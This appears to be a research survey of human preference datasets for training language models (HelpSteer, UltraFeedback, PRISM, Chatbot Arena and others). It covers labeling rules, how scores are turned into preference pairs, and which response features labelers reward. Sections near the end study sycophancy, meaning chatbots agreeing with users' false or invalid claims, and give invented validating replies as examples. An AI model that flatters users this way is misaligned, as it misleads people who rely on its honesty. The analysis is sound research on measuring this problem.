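For *HelpSteer*, NVIDIA had human labelers score responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes, to record why a response was good. The table shows how closely each of the four correlated with helpfulness in the first two versions, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Attribute | What a high score means | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
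|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Gives the user what they wanted | | |
| Correctness | Contains no errors and leaves out nothing required | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | Clear and consistent | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | Uses the vocabulary of an expert | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | Long or wordy for what the prompt asked | 0.26 | 0.06 |

These correlations are the closest thing NVIDIA has published to an implicit value profile for the scores. In HelpSteer2, correctness accounts for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness (0.943 squared) and verbosity for less than 1%. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, verbosity was among the traits voters rewarded most.

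The figure for correctness should be discounted somewhat, however, because the same person gave both scores, and a good impression of a response could have raised both. The definitions also overlap. In one training example, a user asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the response just copies the first sentence. Nothing in the response is false, but its scores in the guidelines are 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness because it leaves out most of the content.

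### Labelers and their disagreements

For the first HelpSteer, NVIDIA hired about 200 people in the United States through Scale AI. They had to pass an English assessment, take a course and complete a test in which they rated 35 responses. Only one person scored each response.

*HelpSteer2* describes a much more expensive process, in which about 1,000 US labelers took part and at least three rated each response. If the labelers' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response. NVIDIA then kept the three closest ratings and dropped the whole prompt if those still differed by more than two points. It also removed labelers who often disagreed with others. The final dataset leaves out about half of the annotations.

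Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first batches to 0.791 in the finished data, measured with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Clearer guidelines and extra reviews explain part of the rise, but discarding the ratings that disagreed would also have raised agreement. *HelpSteer2* acknowledges that some disagreements came from personal preference rather than misunderstanding.

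### From scores to choices with written reasons

Two responses can both deserve a score of 3 even though one is better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) therefore adds a second set of labels for the same responses. After scoring both responses, labelers chose the better one, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a short explanation. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. Labelers consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

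The guidelines for this task come closer to a literal constitution than anything else in these datasets. They list four criteria and tell labelers to settle conflicts in favor of the higher one:

1. Instruction-following
2. Correctness
3. Formatting
4. Clarity

Constitutions extracted from labels usually lack such an order, which is why applying them in different ways can produce different choices.

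More specific rules appear under these headings. A response should win if it challenges a false premise or expresses uncertainty when a question has no definitive answer. Unnecessary wordiness counts against a response, and the shorter of two otherwise tied responses should win.

This dataset's criteria rank formatting above clarity, so they explicitly favor something that Arena voters reward without instructions. In one published example, two responses explain photosynthesis correctly. The longer one, with numbered stages and a bulleted list, is rated "slightly better" for its style, formatting and some additional facts. The rule favoring shorter responses doesn't apply because formatting has already broken the tie.

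For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the scale and the written reasons but recruited more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Labelers needed a relevant degree for science prompts, software work experience for code prompts, and fluency for prompts in the 13 languages other than English. They could search the internet but not use language models. The guidelines added criteria for some of these tasks, such as whether code has enough comments and whether the response is in the expected language.

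| Dataset | Labelers per item | What they recorded | Final agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 1 | Five scores | |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | Five scores | 0.791 for helpfulness |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 3 to 5 | A choice, its strength and a reason | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 | A choice, its strength and a reason | 0.890 |

The high agreement in the last two rows also depends on filtering. Before filtering, kappa for HelpSteer2-Preference was 0.489. For example, suppose five labelers score a pair −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favor Response 1 and positive numbers favor Response 2. NVIDIA's rule keeps the three scores closest to each other (1, 2 and 2) and rounds their average of 1.67 to 2, so the final label favors Response 2. The label doesn't record that two of the five labelers preferred Response 1.

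Discarding the two outlying judgments improves the data if those labelers were careless, but hides a real disagreement if they wanted something different from an assistant. The filter also removes pairs in which even the three closest judgments are far apart, and Wang and colleagues write that such a task may have been "overly subjective". Questions about contested values seem especially likely to split labelers this way, so the filter may remove the pairs that would reveal most about their values.

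The strength of a preference may also depend on who managed the labelers. In the three parts of HelpSteer3-Preference that Scale AI handled, labelers most often judged one response "better" than the other. In the multilingual part, which the company Translated handled, verdicts clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained labelers differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality.

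### One set of scores, three winners

Training with DPO or an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model requires first converting the scores into pairs. In this invented example, a user asks for a cheap three-day plan for Lisbon, and a labeler scores four responses on UltraFeedback's scales.

| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean | Overall (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
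| A: short, accurate plan that warns prices may have changed | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 | 7 |
| B: rich, detailed plan that includes a restaurant that doesn't exist | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.75 | 7 |
| C: solid plan with one wrong opening time | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 8 |
| D: says it can't look up prices and suggests a guidebook | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.00 | 3 |

Response A wins by the mean, B by helpfulness alone and C by the overall score. The labels are the same each time, but a model trained on the resulting pairs could learn to be careful, to be as detailed as possible, or to do reasonably well at everything. Taking the mean gives truthfulness and honesty half the total weight, so it isn't a neutral choice.

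The values a pair favors also depend on which response is rejected. If A is chosen over B, the pair favors accuracy over detail, but if A is chosen over D, it favors answering over declining.

For the most popular version of UltraFeedback, the company Hugging Face chose the highest-scoring response to each prompt and rejected one of the other three at random. In the Lisbon example, whether the pair contains any lesson about declining would depend on a one-in-three draw. Wang and colleagues describe the score as the mean of the four aspects, but according to the description published with the data, it was the separate overall score.

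In late 2023, Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling tools, found responses that had harsh critiques but a perfect overall score of 10. Some very bad responses had been marked as chosen. Argilla made its own version using the mean of the aspect scores instead, and the UltraFeedback team later corrected the overall scores.

A second problem is overlap with test questions. Cui and colleagues included every prompt from TruthfulQA, a widely used test of how truthful a model is, so a model trained on UltraFeedback may have already seen those questions. The team searched for overlap with three other test sets, removed 48 prompts, and advised users to check any others themselves. Later cleaned versions leave out the TruthfulQA prompts, so results from "UltraFeedback" are hard to compare unless researchers say which version they used.

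NVIDIA has converted HelpSteer2's scores in more than one way. To train a chatbot with DPO, *HelpSteer2* takes the response with the higher helpfulness score as the chosen one and discards ties, which removes more than a quarter of the pairs. For a later round of training, a reward model predicted the scores of newly written responses, and the researchers ranked them by a formula:

$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \cdot \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \cdot \text{correctness} + 0.45 \cdot \text{coherence}$$

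A response with scores of 3, 2 and 4 on these attributes beats one with 2, 4 and 4 on helpfulness but loses on goodness, by 5.35 to 6.30. The researchers chose these weights because they best separated good responses from bad ones in RewardBench, a test of reward models. The relative importance of correctness and helpfulness therefore came from a benchmark, and no labeler gave an opinion on it.

Verbosity is the clearest example of how much the conversion can matter. The guidelines define a wordy response but don't specify whether wordiness is good. When NVIDIA trained a chatbot to write responses with requested scores, *HelpSteer* requested the maximum verbosity score, 4. Responses in the next version of the data were about three times as long, and *HelpSteer2* requested a 2. *HelpSteer2* also gave verbosity a negative weight when testing its reward model on RewardBench. Averaging all five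 HelpSteer attributes would instead reward verbosity as much as correctness.

### How much the strength of a preference counts

The ordinary Bradley–Terry method ignores how much better the chosen response is. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues tried a version that minimizes

$$-m \log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

which is the usual formula multiplied by m. Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A pair with a large difference therefore has three times the weight of one with a small difference. Under the guidelines, a "slightly better" response should have no advantage in correctness or instruction-following, so this weighting gives less influence to pairs that differ mainly in formatting or clarity.

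The weighted version scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% for the ordinary one. A reward model trained to predict helpfulness scores reached 93.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that label format matters little if training uses all the information in the labels. That holds for accuracy on this benchmark, but two reward models with nearly equal accuracy could still rank responses differently when the criteria conflict.

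### Refusals and contested questions

A model can learn little about refusing harmful requests from UltraFeedback or the HelpSteer series. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately add safety conversations to UltraFeedback, and NVIDIA screened unsafe material out of HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Labelers therefore had few chances to reward a justified refusal.

A refusal would generally score low on these criteria. In HelpSteer2, a response that doesn't attempt the task belongs at the bottom of the correctness scale. On UltraFeedback's instruction-following scale, a refusal would probably get a 1, although high scores for truthfulness and honesty could partly offset that, as they do for response D in the Lisbon example. HelpSteer2's guidelines make one exception for responses that decline because they have no internet access, which should rate higher than responses that make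 up facts.

A reward model trained on such data may still favor refusals. RewardBench's safety tests check whether a reward model prefers refusing an unsafe request. A model trained on HelpSteer2 was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 56.8% for the same base model trained on the first HelpSteer. NVIDIA's researchers hadn't expected the high score and suggest that helpfulness and safety may be implicitly linked. The score is weak evidence about what labelers think of refusals, because the data was never meant to cover them.

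The criteria also offer little guidance on contested moral and political questions. None of them covers whether an assistant should take sides, and scoring correctness assumes that a question has a right answer. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asks how to prevent and treat eczema, and a response that blames a tainted body and soul and recommends spiritual guidance gets a 0 for correctness. Few people would object to that score, but the correctness scale is of no use for a question about abortion or immigration.

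The closest thing to a relevant rule is in HelpSteer2-Preference, which favors uncertainty when a question has no definitive answer. The rule seems meant for factual questions, but a labeler could reasonably apply it to moral ones too, which would reward noncommittal answers. HelpSteer2's labelers also skipped questions about the assistant's identity and characteristics, so the data contains no judgments about how a chatbot should describe itself.

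Written criteria don't remove the labelers' own standards, either. *HelpSteer* warns that its ratings probably reflect what people in the United States consider helpful.

### Outside checks on the labels

There is much less evidence about what these labels reward in practice than for the datasets in the previous sections. Movva and colleagues used WIMHF to measure win-rate effects in seven datasets, but not in UltraFeedback or HelpSteer.

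*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked the labels by having an independent reward model score both responses in every pair. In UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and two other datasets, the model scored the chosen response higher only 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers suspect that some choices were arbitrary or were between nearly identical responses. They also blame the use of simple mean scores to make pairs from HelpSteer.

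The result measures agreement between two judges, and the reward model had learned from a mixture of preference datasets, so a label it disagrees with isn't necessarily wrong. The figure also doesn't show which features the labels favor. Djuhera and colleagues also had a language model sort the prompts by task, and about half of the prompts in each dataset were requests for information. That fits with the lack of material on contested values, though requests for information can also concern politics.

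Other work on UltraFeedback addresses different questions. Henneking and Beger tested their constitutions only on pairs whose scores clearly differed. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to study training on UltraFeedback, but the autoencoder's features come from the internal activity of the model being trained, so they are at best indirect evidence about the labels.

The written reasons in the newer HelpSteer datasets could support a better audit because they record what labelers believed they were rewarding, but these reasons may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model to write out a labeler's reason before choosing a response, and another only to choose. The model that only chose scored higher on RewardBench, at 90.0% compared with 88.1%. There were fewer than 7,000 training examples, so the gap could have several causes, but Wang and colleagues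 think the model may learn more from the choices alone than from people's explanations of them.

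## The same features compared across datasets

The profiles in the last three sections are hard to compare because WIMHF learns a separate set of features for each dataset. "Expresses uncertainty" in HH-RLHF and "cautious, noncommittal framing" on Chatbot Arena may or may not be the same feature. To find out whether two datasets reward different things, researchers have to look for the same features in both.

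### Twelve features in five datasets

Movva and colleagues chose twelve features that seemed interesting and general enough to appear in many kinds of conversation. For 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets, a language model, GPT-5 mini, labeled which response showed each feature more, if either did. The researchers used these labels to calculate each feature's effect on win rate, holding length constant, and left out any feature that applied to fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs. They plotted the effects without printing exact values, so the table gives only the direction of the clearest results.

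| Feature of the response | Rewarded in | Penalized in |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, concrete answer | All the datasets | |
| Headings, lists and other formatting | All the datasets | |
| Flippant joke instead of advice | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal, expressive tone | Chatbot Arena, Reddit | PRISM, HH-RLHF |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Arena voters and Reddit readers often reward features that the labelers of HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment penalize. For example, an informal tone helps a response a good deal on the Arena but hurts it in PRISM, where informality has the largest effect of all twelve features.

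The agreement on directness is better supported than the agreement on formatting. In WIMHF's separate profiles of each dataset, direct advice gains 36 points in Community Alignment, 31 on Reddit and 7 in HH-RLHF, although it is compared with a different alternative each time. On formatting, Community Alignment shows an even stronger preference than the Arena, with prose losing 48 points to lists. But none of the 24 features for HH-RLHF concerns layout, and in PRISM the absence of lists has a small positive effect that may be zero.

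Datasets that reward direct answers can still differ in how confident those answers should sound. Reddit readers favor definitive answers by 8 points. In PRISM, where many conversations concern subjects like abortion and religion, expressing uncertainty loses 10 points, but asserting a definitive opinion loses 8, and declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic loses 14. PRISM's raters favor a response that discusses the subject in a balanced way.

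The test can't show what share of all preferences conflict, because the twelve features aren't a random sample and a feature that divides the datasets is more interesting than one they agree on. It also doesn't directly test refusals of harmful requests, where the conflict looks sharpest. The Arena's penalty of 31 points applies to refusing requests in general, while HH-RLHF's penalty of 14 points applies to engaging with a violent or illegal request. Arena voters and Anthropic's workers might well agree that a chatbot shouldn't refuse an innocent request.

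### A common set of preferences

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*. They find that 21 categories cover nearly everything people prefer in a response, and that these categories generalize across topics.

The researchers started from the 33,000 Arena conversations that LMSYS released in 2023 and kept the 18,319 that were in English, had only one exchange and had a clear winner. They gave GPT-4o each pair of responses with the visitor's choice and had it list the likely reasons for that choice. This produced 4,469 different phrases. They then had GPT-4o merge the phrases into 230 categories and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the conversations. The most common were clarity (48% of conversations), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

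To check the categories, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 people 20 pairs of responses each, told them which response had won, and asked them why. The options included GPT-4o's reason for that pair, reasons taken from other pairs, and "other reason(s)". People chose GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time.

This shows that the reasons sound plausible to someone who already knows the result, but not that they would predict the result of a new pair, which is how Inverse Constitutional AI tests its principles. Almost any good answer is clear, so "clarity" can explain many choices after the fact. The list also doesn't show which quality matters more when two conflict. GPT-4o had to phrase each preference as a wish for more of something, and the list includes both thoroughness and conciseness, although a response that gains one often loses some of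 the other.

All the conversations come from Chatbot Arena, so the claim that the categories generalize applies only across topics within that dataset. Even there, the mix of categories varies by subject. Humor and engagement rarely explain a choice in computer science but do so much more often in the arts and humanities.

The word "basis" helps to show why the two findings are compatible. In linear algebra, a basis is a set of directions from which one can build every vector in a space, using different amounts of each. Suppose that dataset D rewards a response y according to

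$$r_D(y) = \sum_k w_{D,k}\, f_k(y)$$

where f_k(y) is how much of feature k the response shows and w_{D,k} is the weight that the dataset's labels give to that feature. Vodrahalli and colleagues argue that a short list of features is enough. Movva and colleagues find that the weights differ between datasets, sometimes even in sign. Humor can be on a list that works everywhere and still have a positive weight on Reddit and a negative one in HH-RLHF.

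The disagreement is therefore mostly about how broadly to define a preference. Nearly everyone wants a clear and relevant answer, but people differ on whether a joke or a blunt opinion improves it. A developer choosing between datasets needs the weights, which the list of 21 doesn't include. To find out whether any of the weights are also shared across datasets, researchers would have to label the same categories in several of them and count losses as well as wins.

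### Measuring agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers often measure it by how much the chatbot agrees with the user, but a chatbot should agree when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore measures agreement and the soundness of the user's claim separately.

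A language model sorts each response into one of seven types, which form a scale from 0 to 6. The replies in this table are invented answers to a user who writes, "The Great Wall of China is visible from space, so I'm opening my speech with that."

| Score | Type | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong challenge | That's a myth, so choose another opening. |
| 1 | Soft challenge | You may want to check that, because astronauts have had trouble seeing it. |
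| 2 | Clarifying question | Where did you read that? |
| 3 | Neutral | People have been making that claim for a long time. |
| 4 | Omission | Gives tips on delivery and doesn't mention the claim |
| 5 | Implicit validation | Writes an opening paragraph around the claim |
| 6 | Explicit validation | Yes, it is, and it will make a great opening. |

If the user had written that the Earth orbits the Sun, a score of 6 would be correct and a 0 would be wrong. The grading model therefore also labels the claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported ("turmeric cures arthritis"), contested ("remote work is more productive"), based on religion or values, or unverifiable ("my boss yelled at me today"). A response counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that needs challenging. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback.

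Many messages contain both a sound claim and an unsound one. In one of the study's examples, a user's landlord ignored black mold for six months, the user's daughter became ill, and the user plans to use several accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. Two replies express sympathy and validate the user's anger, but only the first is sycophantic. It says that posting reviews across platforms is just sharing what happened. The second says that warning people is legitimate but fake reviews aren't, and suggests one honest, documented review.

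Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and graded those in which the user made at least one claim. Their main measure, the margin, is the share of pairs in which labelers chose the more agreeable response minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

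| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Win rate of the more agreeable response, without ties | 59% | 59% | 52% |

Pairs whose responses don't differ on a feature bring its margin closer to zero, as they do with the strength score from *Feedback Forensics*. HH-RLHF has a larger margin than Chatbot Arena only because its responses differ in agreeability more often. When responses do differ, the more agreeable one wins equally often in both datasets, but barely more than half the time in Community Alignment.

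The totals also depend somewhat on the grader. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis on parts of the data with two other models as graders. The margin stayed positive in every dataset, and Community Alignment always had the smallest, at 1.5 to 3.4 points. But with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the Arena's margin was 10.2 points and HH-RLHF's only 7.1. Any two graders gave the same answer about which response was more agreeable, if either, for only 54% to 61% of pairs. It is therefore uncertain whether HH-RLHF or the Arena has the larger margin, but much more certain that both have larger margins than Community Alignment.

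### Which claims the labels want a chatbot to accept

Margins for particular kinds of claims differ more than the totals do.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
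| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| All claims, low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| All claims, high stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

In all three datasets, labelers prefer responses that agree with a valid factual claim, as they should. When the claim is an invalid moral one, Arena voters favor the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, a larger margin than for valid factual claims, while Community Alignment labelers slightly favor the less agreeable response.

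These figures are less precise than they look. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report every cell with more than 100 pairs but don't give the number in each. If a cell had 100 pairs and half were ties, its margin would be uncertain by about 14 points either way. With that much uncertainty, the true margins behind the −2.3 and +3.4 could easily be zero, though the Arena's +23.4 would still be clearly positive.

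Stakes are the harm a wrong response could do, which is low for a claim about a minor preference and high for one that affects someone's health or savings. On the Arena, the margin more than doubles from low to high stakes, so voters favor agreement most where a mistaken endorsement would do the most damage. In HH-RLHF, the margin falls by three quarters over the same range.

Even on the Arena, voters don't always favor agreement with invalid claims. When users make an invalid claim but invite criticism or ask an open question, voters prefer the less agreeable response by 3.5 points. When users make a valid claim but seem defensive or seem to want validation, voters prefer the more agreeable response by 21.8 points. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, a defensive or validation-seeking attitude also raises the margin for the more agreeable response to valid claims.

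### Does human feedback teach flattery?

The idea that preference data encourages sycophancy owes much to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then entered all the features into one regression to estimate the effect of each with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which response a worker chose. They concluded that human preferences probably explain part of the sycophancy they found in five commercial assistants.

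Their evidence was more mixed than later accounts of the conclusion imply. No single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and workers also preferred truthful responses. But the regression controlled for truthfulness, so the preference for responses that matched users' beliefs can't be explained just by users usually being right, at least if GPT-4 could tell what was true.

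*ELEPHANT* (2025) looked for social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's self-image, in 1,404 requests for personal advice (946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 99 from UltraFeedback). The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, which is the part of social sycophancy closest to agreeing with a false claim. The comparison pools the three datasets, so it doesn't reveal differences between them, and GPT-4 rather than a person labeled the UltraFeedback pairs.

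Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that their results weaken the simple account that people generally prefer flattery and chatbots learn it from them. The overall margins are small, and much of the preference for agreement is for agreement with claims that deserve it. When they counted only inappropriate agreement, the margin fell to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

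Those last figures are small mainly because in at least 80% of pairs, both responses agree inappropriately or neither does. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred response agrees inappropriately in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected response does in 6.4%. An inappropriately agreeable response therefore wins about 58% of the time against one that isn't. In Chatbot Arena, it wins about 55% of the time. These rates are nearly as high as the 59% for agreement in general, so when the two responses differ, the labels in both datasets do favor inappropriate agreement.

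They penalize unwarranted disagreement more heavily, at least on the Arena. When only one of two responses wrongly challenges a valid claim, that response wins about 26% of the time on the Arena and about 41% in HH-RLHF. Users have good reason to dislike such responses, but a reward model that can't tell a valid claim from an invalid one may learn from these pairs to avoid disagreement altogether. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar concern, that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded. They didn't test this by training a model on the labels.

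The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 separate examples. In all 24 disagreements, it flagged inappropriate agreement where most of the judges didn't. It therefore probably flagged some acceptable responses in the preference data too, which would make the labelers' choices look worse than they were.

Preference labels may also matter less for sycophancy than the earlier stages of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a version after each stage. On three measures of sycophancy, the models' scores before preference optimization were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference optimization raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The study tested whole training recipes, so it can't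 show what effect HH-RLHF or the Arena votes would have on their own. Given these results and the Meta study, "human feedback teaches flattery" is too broad a claim. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that some datasets reward agreement with some false claims, and that the Arena does so most strongly on moral questions.

### How much of the labels the features explain

Some profiles are much more complete than others, which limits how well they can be compared. Movva and colleagues compare a regression on WIMHF's features with one on the full embeddings and with a reward model. The last column of the table gives the share of the reward model's advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5) that the features capture.

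| Dataset | AUC, features | AUC, embeddings | AUC, reward model | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The 93% for the Arena is relative to what the reward model predicts, not to the votes themselves. The reward model predicts Arena votes less well than it predicts the labels of any other dataset in the table, so the features capture nearly all of a rather weak signal. The rest of the variation in votes may be noise, or may depend on things that neither model captures, such as whether a fact is correct.

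HH-RLHF has the least complete profile, even though its labels are more predictable than the Arena's. More than two thirds of the shortfall is already present in the embeddings, before WIMHF reduces them to 32 features, so a longer list of features wouldn't help much. Part of the shortfall comes from leaving out the prompt. When Movva and colleagues added terms for how the response relates to the prompt, the embedding model's AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, a larger gain than on the average dataset. Most of the gap to the reward model remained, and they suggest it may partly reflect whether a response is correct for its particular prompt.

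The regression by Sharma and colleagues suggests that these labels aren't inherently hard to explain. Its 23 features predicted 71.3% of the workers' choices in new pairs, while a preference model with 52 billion parameters predicted about 72%. Guessing would get 50%, so the regression achieved about 97% of the large model's improvement over guessing.

The two results aren't directly comparable, since one uses accuracy and the other AUC. Sharma and colleagues also used only the helpfulness conversations, so their result wasn't affected by workers rewarding compliance in one task and rejecting it in the other. GPT-4 must also have used the user's message, because a response alone doesn't show whether it matches the user's beliefs. WIMHF's small effects for HH-RLHF are therefore weak evidence that the dataset's workers had weak preferences.

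## How prompts, candidate responses and labelers shape the profile

Two groups of labelers with the same preferences can produce datasets that reward opposite behavior if they see different responses. In a hypothetical example, users ask whether euthanasia should be legal. Every labeler in both groups would give 0 points to a response that declines to answer, 1 point to one that takes a side and 2 points to one that sets out both sides, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The first group's responses come from models that either decline or take a side, so its dataset favors taking a side. The second group's come from models that either take a side or set out both, so its dataset disfavors taking a side.

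| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What each of the 1,000 pairs contrasts | Taking a side and declining | Taking a side and setting out both |
| Wins for the response that takes a side | 731 | 269 |
| Win-rate effect of taking a side | +46 points | −46 points |

The two groups differ only in the responses that the opinionated ones were compared with, but an auditor would conclude that the first group likes opinionated chatbots and the second dislikes them. In a dataset with 500 pairs of each kind, taking a side would have no effect.

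Real datasets usually differ in their prompts, responses and labelers all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these caused a difference between two profiles.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM and Community Alignment are a close real-world match for this example. Their labelers received the same instruction to talk to a chatbot about their values, but the responses were generated differently.

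For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a site for finding study participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that represented the person's values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models from a pool of 21, each instructed to use no more than 50 words, answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, writing two answers at each turn.

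Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected the Community Alignment dataset for Meta and describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons aren't in English. Labelers picked the best of four responses, first to ready-made prompts and then to their own. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses. On the first turn it wrote three together, under an instruction to make them "represent diverse values", and a fourth separately without that instruction. On later turns it wrote all four together under the instruction. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of response in a set makes a similar one less likely.

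Movva and colleagues ran WIMHF on the English parts of PRISM and Community Alignment. In PRISM, 13 of 23 features significantly predicted the choices, compared with 29 of 31 in Community Alignment. The table gives examples from each.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Win-rate effect (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences, not a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 | 23% |
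| PRISM | Substantive information in reply to a prompt about abortion | +11 | 4% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | No mention of being an AI | +8 | 15% |
| PRISM | Answers only "yes" | −32 | 3% |
| Community Alignment | No emphasis on community or social ties | +20 | 17% |
| Community Alignment | Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | +17 | 20% |
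| Community Alignment | Focus on luxury and exclusivity | −10 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −25 | 27% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 | 13% |

PRISM's features mostly concern whether a chatbot engages with the subject and in what tone. Using a different method, Kirk and colleagues similarly found that refusals lowered a response's rating, as phrases like "As an AI" did to a lesser extent. Findeis and colleagues report that raters in PRISM, like those in Chatbot Arena, favor verbosity, confidence and factual correctness, but that PRISM's raters prefer more polite and less casual language.

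Community Alignment's features concern what the chatbot recommends. One is a preference for traditional choices that respect authority. None of PRISM's 23 features resembles it, even though PRISM's participants talked about religion, abortion and politics.

Movva and colleagues think this contrast probably comes from how the responses were generated, but the prompts differ too. Llama also wrote Community Alignment's ready-made prompts, under instructions that ruled out politics, health, hate speech and human rights. Chatbots often refuse or hedge on those subjects, so the prompts probably explain part of the difference in willingness to engage. For PRISM, Movva and colleagues compared only the best-rated and worst-rated answers to each message, which probably makes effects like the +44 look stronger than they would across all pairs.

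A comparison within PRISM avoids some of these problems. Participants rated answers from different models on the first turn and two answers from the same model on later turns. Kirk and colleagues found that the later answers were more alike in style and content and received closer ratings. The same people therefore expressed weaker preferences when the responses differed less.

### Changing only the responses

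Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied the responses but kept the prompts and the labeler fixed. They prepared three sets of responses to the opening prompts from PRISM. For the first, Llama 3.3 70B wrote each response independently. The second was PRISM's original set from 21 models. For the third, Llama wrote the responses together and was instructed to represent diverse values.

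GPT-4o then labeled every pair by choosing the response closer to a given value. The four values were the ends of two scales that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first.

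The researchers trained models on each set of labels and had GPT-4o judge whether the trained model or the original was closer to the intended value. These are the win rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference.

| Value that GPT-4o favored | One model, independent responses | 21 models | One model, deliberately diverse responses |
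|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

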